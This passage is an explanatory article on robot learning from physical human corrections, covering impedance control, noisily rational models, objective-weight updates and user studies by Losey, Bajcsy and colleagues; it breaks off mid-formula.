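# How robots learn what people want from physical corrections, emergency stops and takeovers

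## What counts as a physical correction, and why would a robot learn from it?

Learning from physical corrections is a field of robotics in which a robot uses a person's pushes, hand-guiding, stop-button presses and takeovers as evidence of how that person wants a task done. It draws on the older fields of physical human-robot interaction, which studies how machines should behave when people touch them, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals behind behaviour. An intervention is any human act that changes or stops what a robot is doing. A correction is an intervention that moves the robot's behaviour towards what the person wants.

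A common example comes from Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. A robot arm is carrying someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, but holds it so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person pushes the robot's hand down.

Arms that work close to people usually run impedance control. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to a point moving along its planned path. The spring pulls the arm back towards the path, and the damper resists sudden motion away from it or towards it. If e is the arm's offset from the plan and u is the force the person applies, then in the form that Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give for it, the arm obeys

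M·ë + B·ė + K·e = u

where ė and ë are the speed and acceleration of the offset, and M, B and K set how heavy, how sluggish and how stiff the arm feels. When the person holds the arm at a steady offset, the first two terms vanish and K·e = u, so twice the push gives twice the displacement. When the person lets go, u drops to zero and the offset soon follows. The mug goes back up. To keep it low, the person has to go on pushing until the task is over.

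This behaviour is good for safety because the arm gives way instead of resisting. Engineers have also designed arms that react by stopping, going limp, moving with the force or changing the timing of their path. Losey and colleagues also describe a controller that becomes less stiff the harder the person pushes, and so learns how firmly to hold its path. All of these reactions leave the path itself unchanged.

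Bajcsy and colleagues instead infer from the push that something is wrong with the robot's objective, the function it uses to score paths. The robot's path is the best one according to that objective, so if the objective matched what the person wanted, the person would have had no reason to spend effort changing the path. This argument holds only if the push was deliberate, since people also bump into robots by accident. The planner must also have found the best path, because a poor search can produce a bad path from a good objective. Even then, the push shows only that the objective contains an error, and the robot still has to work out where.

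Several research groups use the push to change the planned path directly and leave the objective unchanged. This would also keep the mug low. Losey and colleagues prefer to change the objective because the robot can then apply what it learned elsewhere in the task. A robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second table it reaches later.

### Pushing, guiding, stopping and taking over

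A push requires only a moment of contact. The robot can learn from it which direction is better at that point of the path, but it can't tell why from the push alone. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, the length of its path and its posture, and the person could have intended any of these changes.

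In a hand-guided correction, the person takes hold of the arm and moves it to where it should have been, which gives the robot a specific better position as well as a direction. Some arms have a mode that cancels gravity, so that the arm feels weightless. On the Baxter robot, gripping the wrist switches it on. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, had people use hand guidance to correct single waypoints (intermediate positions on a path), for instance when the robot was about to carry a knife too close to some flowers. This takes more handling, because Baxter's arm has seven joints to arrange. Five users trained the robot on grocery-checkout tasks. On average, they made about two hand corrections per task, picked a better path on a screen about three times, and took five and a half minutes in all. They relied more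 on hand corrections as the tasks got harder. With only five users, these figures give just a rough idea of the effort involved.

A person can stop a robot with one press of an emergency stop, without knowing what the right motion would be. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret the press as a preference for the robot freezing in its current position over carrying on. The off-switch game, a model of a person deciding whether to switch off a robot that is about to act, centres on the same choice. The robot can conclude that its next moves were worse than doing nothing, but it doesn't learn what would have been better, and the person is left with an unfinished task.

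In a takeover, the person operates the robot for a while, often remotely (teleoperation), and then hands control back. According to Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, each takeover labels the states the robot passes through with the right actions. The robot therefore collects examples of what to do in the situations where it was failing. Takeovers require the most from the person, who has to notice the trouble in time, know how to operate the robot, and keep operating it until the takeover ends.

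All four differ from a full demonstration, in which the person shows a passive robot the task from start to finish. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, imagine a worker teaching an arm to attach a chair leg. The worker first guides the arm through the whole job, later corrects only the angle of the leg, and finally ranks finished attempts. Demonstrations give the outline of the task, but they are hard to produce on an arm with many joints. Jain and colleagues point out that the person has to supply the position of the hand and the posture of the entire arm at every moment, and keep them consistent in space and time. They compare the problem to web search, where few users could name the best pages for a query but most can click on a better one.

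Rating a robot's finished behaviour takes little physical effort, but Habibian and colleagues report that people find it difficult to score robots consistently on an absolute scale, so many methods show two behaviours and ask which is better. Jeon and colleagues note that people also tend to reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a rating reflects their expectations as well as the robot's performance. Ratings also come too late to change how the robot is carrying the mug now.

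Jeon and colleagues use a toy world to show how demonstrations and corrections differ in the information they give a robot. The robot crosses a grid towards a goal, with a rug in the way, and must learn how much the person cares about avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A demonstration rules out every objective under which the goal is bad, because the person could have led the robot elsewhere and didn't. A correction is nearly as informative about the rug but leaves the goal's value open, because every path the person could have produced by correcting the robot ends at the goal. A correction is therefore evidence only about things it could have changed. In their experiments on which kind of feedback a robot should request, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two paths became better later, for fine-tuning.

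### Objectives and noisily rational people

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of positions or states a robot passes through, such as the mug's route from the cabinet to the table. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, including those off the route, such as "wherever the mug is, lower it to ten centimetres and then move it towards the coaster". Policies are more general but much harder to compute while someone is pushing on the arm, so Losey and colleagues plan a trajectory, follow it with impedance control, and plan again whenever the objective changes.

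The objective itself is usually a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task. In a coffee-carrying task that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate, the relevant features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. Φ(ξ) lists the features, each added up along the trajectory, and θ lists the weights, one number per feature for how much it counts. The score of a trajectory is then

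R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Suppose the mug's high route scores 5 on height and 1.0 on length, while a lower route with a detour scores 2 on height and 1.2 on length. A robot with weights of 0 for height and −1 for length gives the high route a total of −1.0 and the low route −1.2, so it takes the high route, which has the higher total. If the weight on height is −0.1 instead, the totals are −1.5 and −1.4, and the robot takes the low route. The person in the example has weights like the second pair, but the robot is using the first.

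Bajcsy and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the force the person exerts, so a robot that gets the mug down only because somebody keeps pushing it does not count as having done well. One weakness of the weighted sum is that a designer must list the features in advance. Mehta and Losey avoid this by training a neural network to score the person's input above slightly altered versions of it. The linear form is still commonly used, including in the October 2026 work by Merker and colleagues.

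Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from behaviour that is assumed to serve it, whereas ordinary planning starts from θ and finds a trajectory. If a person repeatedly guides the arm along the low route although the high one is shorter, height probably has a negative weight. The same reasoning applies to a push. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account of the 2017 work, describes a robot that infers it should stay farther from a table after somebody pushes it away.

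People are not perfectly consistent, so the inference needs a model of their mistakes. The usual one is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(option) = exp(β·R(option)) / Σ exp(β·R(other options, and this one))

The parameter β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β the person almost always takes the best option. In the mug example, a person who minds height gains 0.1 by choosing the low route. They pick it 73% of the time with β = 10, but only 52% of the time with β = 1. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential shape on the grounds that it is the maximum-entropy distribution, which means it requires the fewest assumptions about the person among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount.

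The robot learns from the person's choice by Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each candidate θ, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that θ, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person minds height or minds only length, and then sees the person choose the low route. With β = 10, someone who minds height would choose that route 73% of the time, and someone who minds only length would choose it 12% of the time. The probability that height matters therefore rises from 50% to 86%. With β = 1 it rises only to 54%, because a person who chooses that erratically might have pushed the mug down for no reason.

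The same scheme covers the older view of pushes as random disturbances. Losey and colleagues observe that this view assumes every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so no push can change the robot's estimate of what the person wants. A single β also describes anyone only crudely. When a person compares two trajectories, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and set it to zero for features the person is not attending to.

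### From yielding to learning

Impedance control goes back to Hogan (1985), who argued in *Impedance Control* that an arm handling objects is mechanically coupled to them, so controlling only its position or force is inadequate. The controller must also govern how the arm responds dynamically to contact. For decades afterwards, research on touch between people and robots focused largely on how robots could respond safely.

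In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) proposed that a user need never show the robot the best trajectory, only one slightly better than its latest proposal. They measured performance by average regret, which is how far, on average, the robot's trajectories fall short of the best ones, as the user would score them. If each improvement closes, on average, a fraction α of the gap to the best trajectory, average regret after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/(α√T), so smaller improvements slow the learning but don't stop it. Persistently biased feedback adds a term to the bound that may not shrink with more rounds.

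In their fuller 2016 study, the robot learned less well when it treated each improved trajectory as an optimal demonstration. On a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, averaged over twenty rounds of feedback, that approach scored 0.45 on checkout tasks and 0.54 on household tasks, while the researchers' own method scored 0.89 and 0.85.

In that work the robot did better on its next attempt. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot learn during the task, so that the arm revises its weights while the person is still pushing and finishes the current job differently. In their study of ten people, participants used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm than they did with impedance control. These methods first treated each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extended them to several connected pushes.

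How much a robot should infer from a correction is still an open question. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections from 120 people and assumed only that the corrected motion was better than the motion it replaced. A person who grabs a robot's arm halfway through a bad movement may be showing it an acceptable way to recover, and might have wanted a quite different motion from the start.

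## How does one push change the robot's objective?

When a person pushes down on a robot arm carrying a mug, the robot measures only a force, which it has to turn into new weights for its objective before the task is over. Losey and colleagues first define the problem of finding the best possible response to a push, then simplify it until a robot can solve it while the person is still pushing. These simplifications also account for many of the method's mistakes.

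### The objective as a hidden state

Let x stand for the robot's state, meaning the positions and speeds of its joints. The robot applies torques u_r at the joints, the person's push adds torques u_h, and the arm moves according to the sum of the two. The reward at each moment is

r = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

Here θ·φ is the weighted sum of features at a single moment, and λ sets the size of the penalty for the person's force.

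If the robot knew θ, it would face a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when the whole state is visible. It would look for the action with the best long-run reward in each state, and nobody would need to push it. In practice, only the person knows θ. Losey and colleagues therefore treat θ as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot must choose actions using pushes as evidence about θ, much as a doctor chooses treatments using symptoms as evidence about a disease.

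To use a push as evidence, the robot needs to know how likely that push would be under each possible θ. Losey and colleagues use the noisily rational model:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Q is the total reward if the arm makes this combined movement now and acts perfectly according to θ from then on. Pushing a high mug down gives a large Q if θ penalises height, and a smaller Q if θ counts only path length.

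A full solution to the POMDP would give the best action for every combination of physical state and belief about θ. A robot with this solution would plan for future pushes, and it might move in a way that prompts an informative correction early on if what it learned would improve the rest of the task. Losey and colleagues mention a more general formulation, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and the robot as players in a game and finds the best behaviour for both.

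### Why the exact solution is too slow

The state of a seven-joint arm takes fourteen numbers, seven positions and seven speeds, and each weight in θ adds another. The robot would also have to plan for every belief it might come to hold about those weights. Losey and colleagues point to a toy problem with a four-dimensional state that solvers of the time could not solve exactly within a second. An arm that someone is pushing needs an answer within about a second.

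Their first simplification is to plan as if the robot will find out the true θ at the next timestep. Researchers call this approximation QMDP. The robot scores each action by its average value over the current belief:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ)·Q(x, u_r; θ) dθ

where b(θ) is the probability the robot gives to each θ. Learning and acting now become separate problems. The robot updates its belief from the latest push and then picks the best action for that belief. The drawback is that it never tries anything out in order to learn, because it always expects to know the answer in a moment. It also plans as though nobody will touch it again. Losey and colleagues are happy with that, because they don't want a robot that relies on people to move it.

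They also replace the belief with a single best estimate, θ̂, the most probable value of θ given the pushes so far. This saves a lot of computation, but the robot no longer tracks how uncertain that estimate is. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives an example in which a person pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop, and there is also a table nearby. The robot learns to avoid both, although the person may not mind it crossing the table. If it tracked its uncertainty, it would be confident about avoiding the laptop but unsure about the table.

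Losey and O'Malley rewrite the learning rule as a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate and its margin of error as noisy measurements come in. The robot can then choose a starting position from which the next correction will be most informative. If no more corrections are coming, it can act cautiously and stay away from the table too.

The last simplification is to plan a trajectory instead of a policy. The robot chooses the path from start to goal, ξ_r, that scores best under θ̂. This also reduces the computation needed for learning, because scoring a path only requires adding up its features, whereas finding Q for a push requires working out the best future behaviour under every θ being considered. But the robot needs a whole path to score, and it has only measured a force at one moment.

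### From a force to an intended trajectory

The intended trajectory, ξ_h, is the whole path that the robot takes the person to have wanted when they pushed it. Losey and colleagues compute it by bending the planned path:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h has one entry per waypoint, with the push recorded at the waypoint where it occurred and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets how strongly neighbouring waypoints move together.

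Suppose the path has fixed ends and three waypoints between them, and consider only their heights. One common choice for A, the velocity norm, penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring waypoints. For three waypoints its rows are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). The inverse, A⁻¹, has the rows (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.75). A unit push at the middle waypoint gives U_h = (0, 1, 0), and with μ = 1 the displacements are

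A⁻¹U_h = (0.5, 1, 0.5)

The middle waypoint moves one unit in the direction of the push, its neighbours move half a unit, and the ends stay where they were. A push at the first waypoint would move the three waypoints by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 units, so the change would fade out along the route.

If A were the identity matrix, which corresponds to ordinary Euclidean distance, the displacements would be (0, 1, 0). The robot would conclude that the person wanted the arm to jump to the new height at one waypoint and then jump back. The sum of the squared changes in displacement between consecutive waypoints, including the fixed ends, is 2 for this spike and 1 for the gradual version. A total of 1 is the lowest possible for a path that moves the middle waypoint by one unit and keeps the ends in place.

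Choosing A means guessing what people mean when they push. Bajcsy and colleagues used a norm based on acceleration in their 2017 experiments, which rounds off the corner at the pushed waypoint. The mathematics comes from *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015), which studied how a robot should adapt a demonstrated movement to a new situation. The paper found that a widely used adaptation method was equivalent to choosing a particular norm, and that a robot could adapt demonstrations more accurately by choosing a norm to suit the task or learning one from the user.

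*Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2019) used simulations and a user study to test how a robot should guess the whole motion a person intends from a single correction. The results suggest that non-Euclidean norms capture people's intentions better than Euclidean ones, particularly when there is little clutter around the robot, and that this can make the learned objective more accurate.

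A person can't express a preference about timing under any of these norms. Bending the path changes where the arm goes, but someone who pushes because the arm is moving too fast can't convey that. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that learning such preferences would require a different way of inferring the intended trajectory, or a return to reasoning about policies.

### From an intended trajectory to new weights

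With two paths to compare, the noisily rational model takes a simpler form:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The first term in the exponent is the score of the intended path. The second represents the person's effort, because bending the path further takes more force. Under this model, people push towards paths they like but may settle for a modest improvement.

To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by a total over every path the person could have wanted. Losey and colleagues approximate that total with Laplace's method, which replaces a difficult function with a bell curve around one point, in this case the robot's current path. The probability then depends on how much better the intended path scores than the planned one. They combine this with a prior, which is also bell-shaped, centred on the robot's initial weights. For a single push, the best estimate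 is the θ′ that maximises

θ′·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2α)

where θ is the old estimate. The first term favours weights under which the intended path beats the planned path by a wide margin. By itself it would push the weights towards infinity, because larger weights always give a wider margin. The second term prevents this by penalising distance from the old weights. Setting the slope to zero gives the update

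θ′ = θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

In the derivation, α is the variance of the prior, so a large α means the designer had little confidence in the initial weights. In use, α acts as a learning rate. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't contain θ. A harder push still has more influence, since it bends the path further and usually changes the features more.

Losey and colleagues call this rule all-at-once learning, because one push can change every weight. Suppose a robot scores the mug's path on closeness to the table and on how upright the cup stays, with weights θ = (0.2, 0.5). Path length also counts, but its weight is fixed, as it was in their simulations. The planned path has feature values of (0.30, 0.90). The person pushes the arm down, and the intended trajectory has values of (0.60, 0.80), so it is much closer to the table but the cup tilts slightly. With α = 0.5,

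θ′ = (0.2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.30, −0.10) = (0.35, 0.45)

The push raised the weight on closeness, as the person wanted, but it also lowered the weight on uprightness, which the person may not have wanted. It is hard to push a seven-joint arm straight down without also turning the cup a little, and the update treats the turn as deliberate. Uprightness now counts only about 1.3 times as much as closeness, down from two and a half times. Another push that changed the features by the same amounts would bring the weights to (0.50, 0.40), and closeness would then count more than uprightness. Losey and colleagues also developed a version that changes only one weight per push.

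A robot can also attribute a correction to the wrong object. In simulations, Ngui and colleagues placed a cup next to the laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. None of the models they trained on the arm's movements could single out the laptop. They all learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood.

After each update, the robot uses the new weights to replan its entire route from start to goal, including the part it has already covered. This happens at every timestep while the person is touching the arm, so a real push produces a series of small updates. Planning from the current position would be quicker, but the plan would then always run through wherever the person had just moved the arm, and they would feel no resistance. Losey and colleagues keep the resistance because it lets people feel where the robot is trying to go, and so whether they need to push again.

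### What the update assumes

The rule had appeared in earlier work. Losey and colleagues show that it matches the one Jain and colleagues used to improve a robot's next attempt, if the intended trajectory is the old path with one waypoint corrected. It also matches a version of maximum margin planning, an earlier method for learning from demonstrations, if the intended trajectory is treated as a new demonstration. Losey and colleagues added a way to obtain the intended trajectory from a force during the task, and a derivation that makes the assumptions explicit.

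One assumption is that pushes are independent given θ, but people often push several times for a single purpose. Someone might push the arm down, tilting the cup, and then push again to straighten it. Taken alone, the first push looks like a request to hold the cup less upright. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* dropped the independence assumption.

The update also reduces each path to a list of feature totals and compares the totals. Wang and Fitzgerald tested similar comparisons on their 876 real corrections by checking how well a learned scoring function recovered the task's goal. They measured error as KL divergence, which is zero when the robot's probabilities for the possible goals exactly match the target probabilities.

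| How the scoring function learned from corrections | Weighted sum of features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole paths | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Comparing the paths step by step | 1.57 | 0.07 |

Wang and Fitzgerald found that comparing whole paths with a weighted sum, the closest match to the all-at-once update, worked much worse than comparing them step by step with a neural network. Most of the gap came from the weighted sum, since step-by-step comparison helped little until a neural network replaced the sum. This was not a direct test of the update, because they trained their functions afterwards on a large set of complete corrected movements, whereas a robot that learns during the task has only a few moments of force from one person. Still, the result suggests that the simple form that makes the update fast also discards much of the information in a correction.

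### Learning against impedance control

In the 2017 study by Bajcsy and colleagues, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with a Kinova JACO2, a seven-jointed arm. The robot started each of three tasks with a wrong objective. In the first it tilted a cup that it should have kept upright, in the second it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop. Each person attempted every task twice with learning and twice with impedance control alone, and the order of the two methods varied between people.

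The researchers couldn't observe people's preferences, so they chose the correct objective themselves. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the desired behaviour while intervening as little as possible.

Besides saving people force and contact time, learning brought the robot's path closer to the desired one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), and the savings in force and time held in each of the three tasks, which took about fifteen seconds each. Participants also filled in a survey with seven-point scales, on which higher scores are better:

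| Survey item | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| The robot's response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large and significant, but answers to the two questions about predictability did not differ significantly. Participants' comments help explain why. One wrote that the robot seemed to "quickly figure out what I cared about". Another found that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. A robot that replans its whole route after a push can suddenly behave quite differently, and people get no warning of the new route. Participants also improved slightly on their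 second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, which may mean the simpler robot is easier to get used to.

Ten people is a small sample, and all had technical backgrounds. People who know nothing about robots might push differently, or might not expect a push to teach the robot anything. The statistics for force, time and cost seem to treat the 120 attempts as separate observations, although attempts by the same person are likely to be similar. That could make the p-values too small. The survey analysis doesn't have this problem, and its main differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

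The design also made the learning problem fairly easy. In each task the robot had only one unknown weight, so it never had to work out which feature a push was meant to correct. The measure of cost covered only the feature that needed to change, so tilting the cup while lowering it would not have increased the measured cost. The experimenters also assigned the objective, so the study shows that people can use pushes to convey a goal they have been shown, but not how well the method learns a preference they hold privately or have never quite put into words.

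### How much do the simplifications cost?

Losey and colleagues compared their method with a fuller solution that they computed offline. They simulated the robot as a point moving in two dimensions, because the fuller solution takes too much computation on a real arm. The robot was carrying a cup in a straight line, and a simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. Whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path, the person guided it back.

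The fuller method assigned a probability to each possible value of θ instead of keeping a single estimate, although it considered only two values, 0 and 1. The correct value was 1, to which it initially gave a 10% probability. As expected, it learned faster than the simplified method and had lower regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the person's objective. It also needed correction at one fewer timestep. Both methods did far better than impedance control.

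In that simulation, the person steered the robot back to the desired path, which is not quite how people act under the noisily rational model. When the simulated person followed the model instead, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller method and 0.62, about 13% higher, for the simplified one. Losey and colleagues describe this gap as negligible compared with the gap to impedance control. That seems fair for this task, but the task was very small, and they had set the learning rate so that the simplified method's first update matched the fuller one's.

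The fuller solution was itself a QMDP, so it too assumed that the robot would know θ at the next timestep. The comparison therefore measures how much a robot loses by keeping one estimate and reasoning over trajectories. It doesn't measure how much a robot loses by never acting to find out what the person wants, because neither robot acted for that purpose. That loss could be larger when there are many features and a well-chosen movement could reveal which one matters.

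### Why not just change the path?

The robot has already computed an intended trajectory, so it could follow that trajectory and leave the weights alone. Losey and O'Malley (2017) developed this approach in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, before the work on learning objectives. Their robot bends the part of the path just ahead of it in the direction of the push, then returns to the original path after a fixed time. They chose the shape of the bend to keep the movement smooth and avoid sudden changes in the force the person feels.

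In one test, ten people held the handle of a robotic wrist exoskeleton. The robot traced a circle on a screen, and people had to steer it around two obstacles it had no information about. With impedance control alone, they applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and pushed for 58% of the time. When the robot could also bend its path, these figures fell to 2.25 newton-metres and 21%, and the movements were smoother. Collisions and errors in following the circle rose slightly, but not significantly.

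So a robot can cut a person's effort by more than half without learning anything about what they want. Because the Berkeley study compared learning only with impedance control, some of the benefit it found may have come from changing the plan after a push. A robot that only bent its path might have achieved part of that benefit.

Losey and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation where a robot carried coffee over a laptop and the simulated person wanted it to go around. One version of the robot adopted the bent path as its new plan. The other used the bent path to update its weights and then replanned. The learning robot needed four corrections before it followed the preferred route by itself. The path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each bend fixed only part of the route.

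After a push, a path-bending robot stores a displacement, such as ten centimetres to the left around that point, while a learning robot changes the weight it gives to a feature, such as distance from obstacles. Because that feature has a value everywhere on the route, the correction also applies in places where the person never touched the robot.

Bending the path could even make things worse farther along. Suppose the robot passes one obstacle on the right of its path and then a second on the left. A push to the left helps with the first, but if the bend extends far enough, it brings the arm closer to the second. A robot that had learned to keep its distance from obstacles would move left and then right.

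This advantage depends on having the right feature. If the robot interprets a push away from a laptop as being about the edge of the table, it will apply that mistake to the rest of the route, whereas deforming the path would cause an error only near the push. Losey and O'Malley also expected path deformation to be faster than replanning a whole trajectory, and perhaps more intuitive for the person. The second expectation fits the results of Bajcsy and colleagues, who tested learning and found no gain in predictability.

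Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, still had the robot estimate the correct trajectory rather than an objective. In the best case their method matched the optimal offline response, and in harder cases it handled noisy and unexpected corrections well. The correct path may be all a robot needs for a route it will follow once, but an objective becomes more useful when the same preference matters at several points along the way. Bajcsy and colleagues left open the separate problem of whether the robot should carry the learned weights over to its next task.

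## Which part of a correction did the person mean?

In the earlier example, the person's push moved the cup down towards the table but also tilted it slightly, so the all-at-once update lowered the weight on keeping the cup upright.

The cup tilts because, under impedance control, a push on the hand produces torques at several joints, and each joint gives way by a different amount. If the shoulder alone turned five degrees, the hand would drop, but the cup would tilt five degrees. The wrist would have to turn back by the same amount to keep the cup level. Someone pushing with one hand can't easily coordinate seven joints, so a push meant to change one feature often changes others.

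If the robot learns from these accidental changes, the result is unintended learning, and the person has to spend further pushes undoing it.

### Learning about one feature at a time

To reduce this problem, Losey and colleagues assume that a person is trying to change only one feature at a time. The robot guesses which one and updates only that feature's weight. The person can still correct a different feature at the next timestep.

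Let Jᵢ be the direction in which the features of the robot's best path would move if weight i changed slightly. Someone who wants to change weight i should push the features roughly along Jᵢ, so

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|)

where ΔΦ is the difference in features between the intended path and the planned one. The formula uses the absolute value because the person may want the weight to go up or down. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long while someone is pushing, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. This gives a simple rule: find the feature that the push changed most, and update only its weight. They also scale the features to have the same sensitivity, since otherwise the robot would be comparing centimetres with degrees.

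In the earlier cup example, the weights were 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for uprightness, and the push changed these features by 0.30 and −0.10. Closeness changed most, so only its weight is updated. With α = 0.5, the new weights are (0.35, 0.5) instead of (0.35, 0.45). The robot learns to carry the cup lower without giving less weight to keeping it upright.

The rule goes wrong when the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If the push had changed closeness by 0.10 and uprightness by −0.30, the robot would have learned only from the accidental change, leaving closeness at 0.2 and cutting uprightness to 0.35.

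In a simulation, a robot had to learn that its user wanted a cup carried closer to the table and didn't mind how close it came to their body. When the simulated user made perfect corrections, the two update rules worked equally well. When the user also tended to pull the cup towards their body, they had to correct the all-at-once robot for 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot for 3.56.

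The researchers then tested both rules with twelve people at Berkeley, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task the robot started with the wrong weight on closeness only, and in the other it started with the wrong weights on both closeness and uprightness. The table compares one-at-a-time learning with all-at-once learning.

| Measure | One weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
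| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Height above the table on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and contact time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The mixed result in the first task is surprising because the person had only one feature to correct. The rule protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. One possible reason is that when a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot didn't update its weight on closeness, while the all-at-once robot would still have learned something about height.

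In the second task, the all-at-once robot's weights moved away from the correct ones partway through, and participants had to undo what they had accidentally taught it. In the survey, participants said the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they meant and needed less undoing. But they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and the paths the robot followed during the tasks had similar regret overall with both methods. So the evidence that one-at-a-time learning improves the robot's objective is stronger than the evidence that it saves people work.

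The researchers also told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so that they wouldn't have to discover this during the tasks. Some participants may have adapted their pushes to suit the rule, so people who don't know it might get different results.

### Letting other corrections settle the question

A robot doesn't have to decide straight away what a push meant. In their 2018 work on uncertainty, Losey and O'Malley replace the single learning rate α with a gain that depends on how sure the robot is about each weight. In the simplest case, where each weight affects only its own feature and by the same amount, the gain for a weight is

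K = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the robot's estimate and N is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections. The robot multiplies the change in the feature by K, adds the result to the weight, and reduces its variance to (1 − K)P.

Suppose the robot is unsure about closeness (variance 1) but fairly sure about uprightness (variance 0.01). If N = 1, the gains are 0.5 and about 0.01, so the same push changes the weights from (0.2, 0.5) to about (0.35, 0.499). The robot mostly ignores the tilt because it already has good reason to think that uprightness matters.

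If both weights were equally uncertain, with variances of 1, both gains would be 0.5 and the weights would become (0.35, 0.45), as in the all-at-once update. Tracking uncertainty therefore can't help the robot work out what a first push meant if it has no earlier knowledge. But the robot can use the remaining uncertainty in both weights to look for a situation in which the next correction will be more informative.

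The robot can compare such situations in advance, because the formula for the new variance doesn't depend on what the person does. In one simulation, when a laptop was too far from the robot's path, small corrections didn't change the laptop feature, so the robot couldn't learn anything about it. The robot chose to start between a laptop and a table when it was equally unsure about both, and closer to the table when it was less sure about the table. The drawback of this formula is that a correction that contradicts the previous one raises the robot's confidence as much as one that agrees with it.

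To act cautiously once corrections stop, the robot finds the best path under its current weights and under each alternative one standard deviation away. It then plans using the set of weights whose best path scores lowest.

Losey and O'Malley tested the learning method on simulated people in 48 arrangements of a coffee-carrying task. In each round, the simulated person corrected only the worst waypoint on the path, which violated the method's assumptions about noise. The robot still learned faster than with a single learning rate. Letting the robot choose the arrangement helped most when it already understood one preference and was unsure about another. They didn't test the method with real people, so they couldn't check whether the errors people make when they push a robot are small or regular enough for the method to work.

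A robot can also interpret several connected corrections together. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk, Losey and Sadigh consider two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so pushing the first towards the right place squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone may conclude that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

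Their method scores the whole sequence of n pushes under each candidate set of weights:

D(θ) = Σ δⁿ⁻ᵏ·R(ξₖ; θ) − γ·Σ‖uₖ‖²

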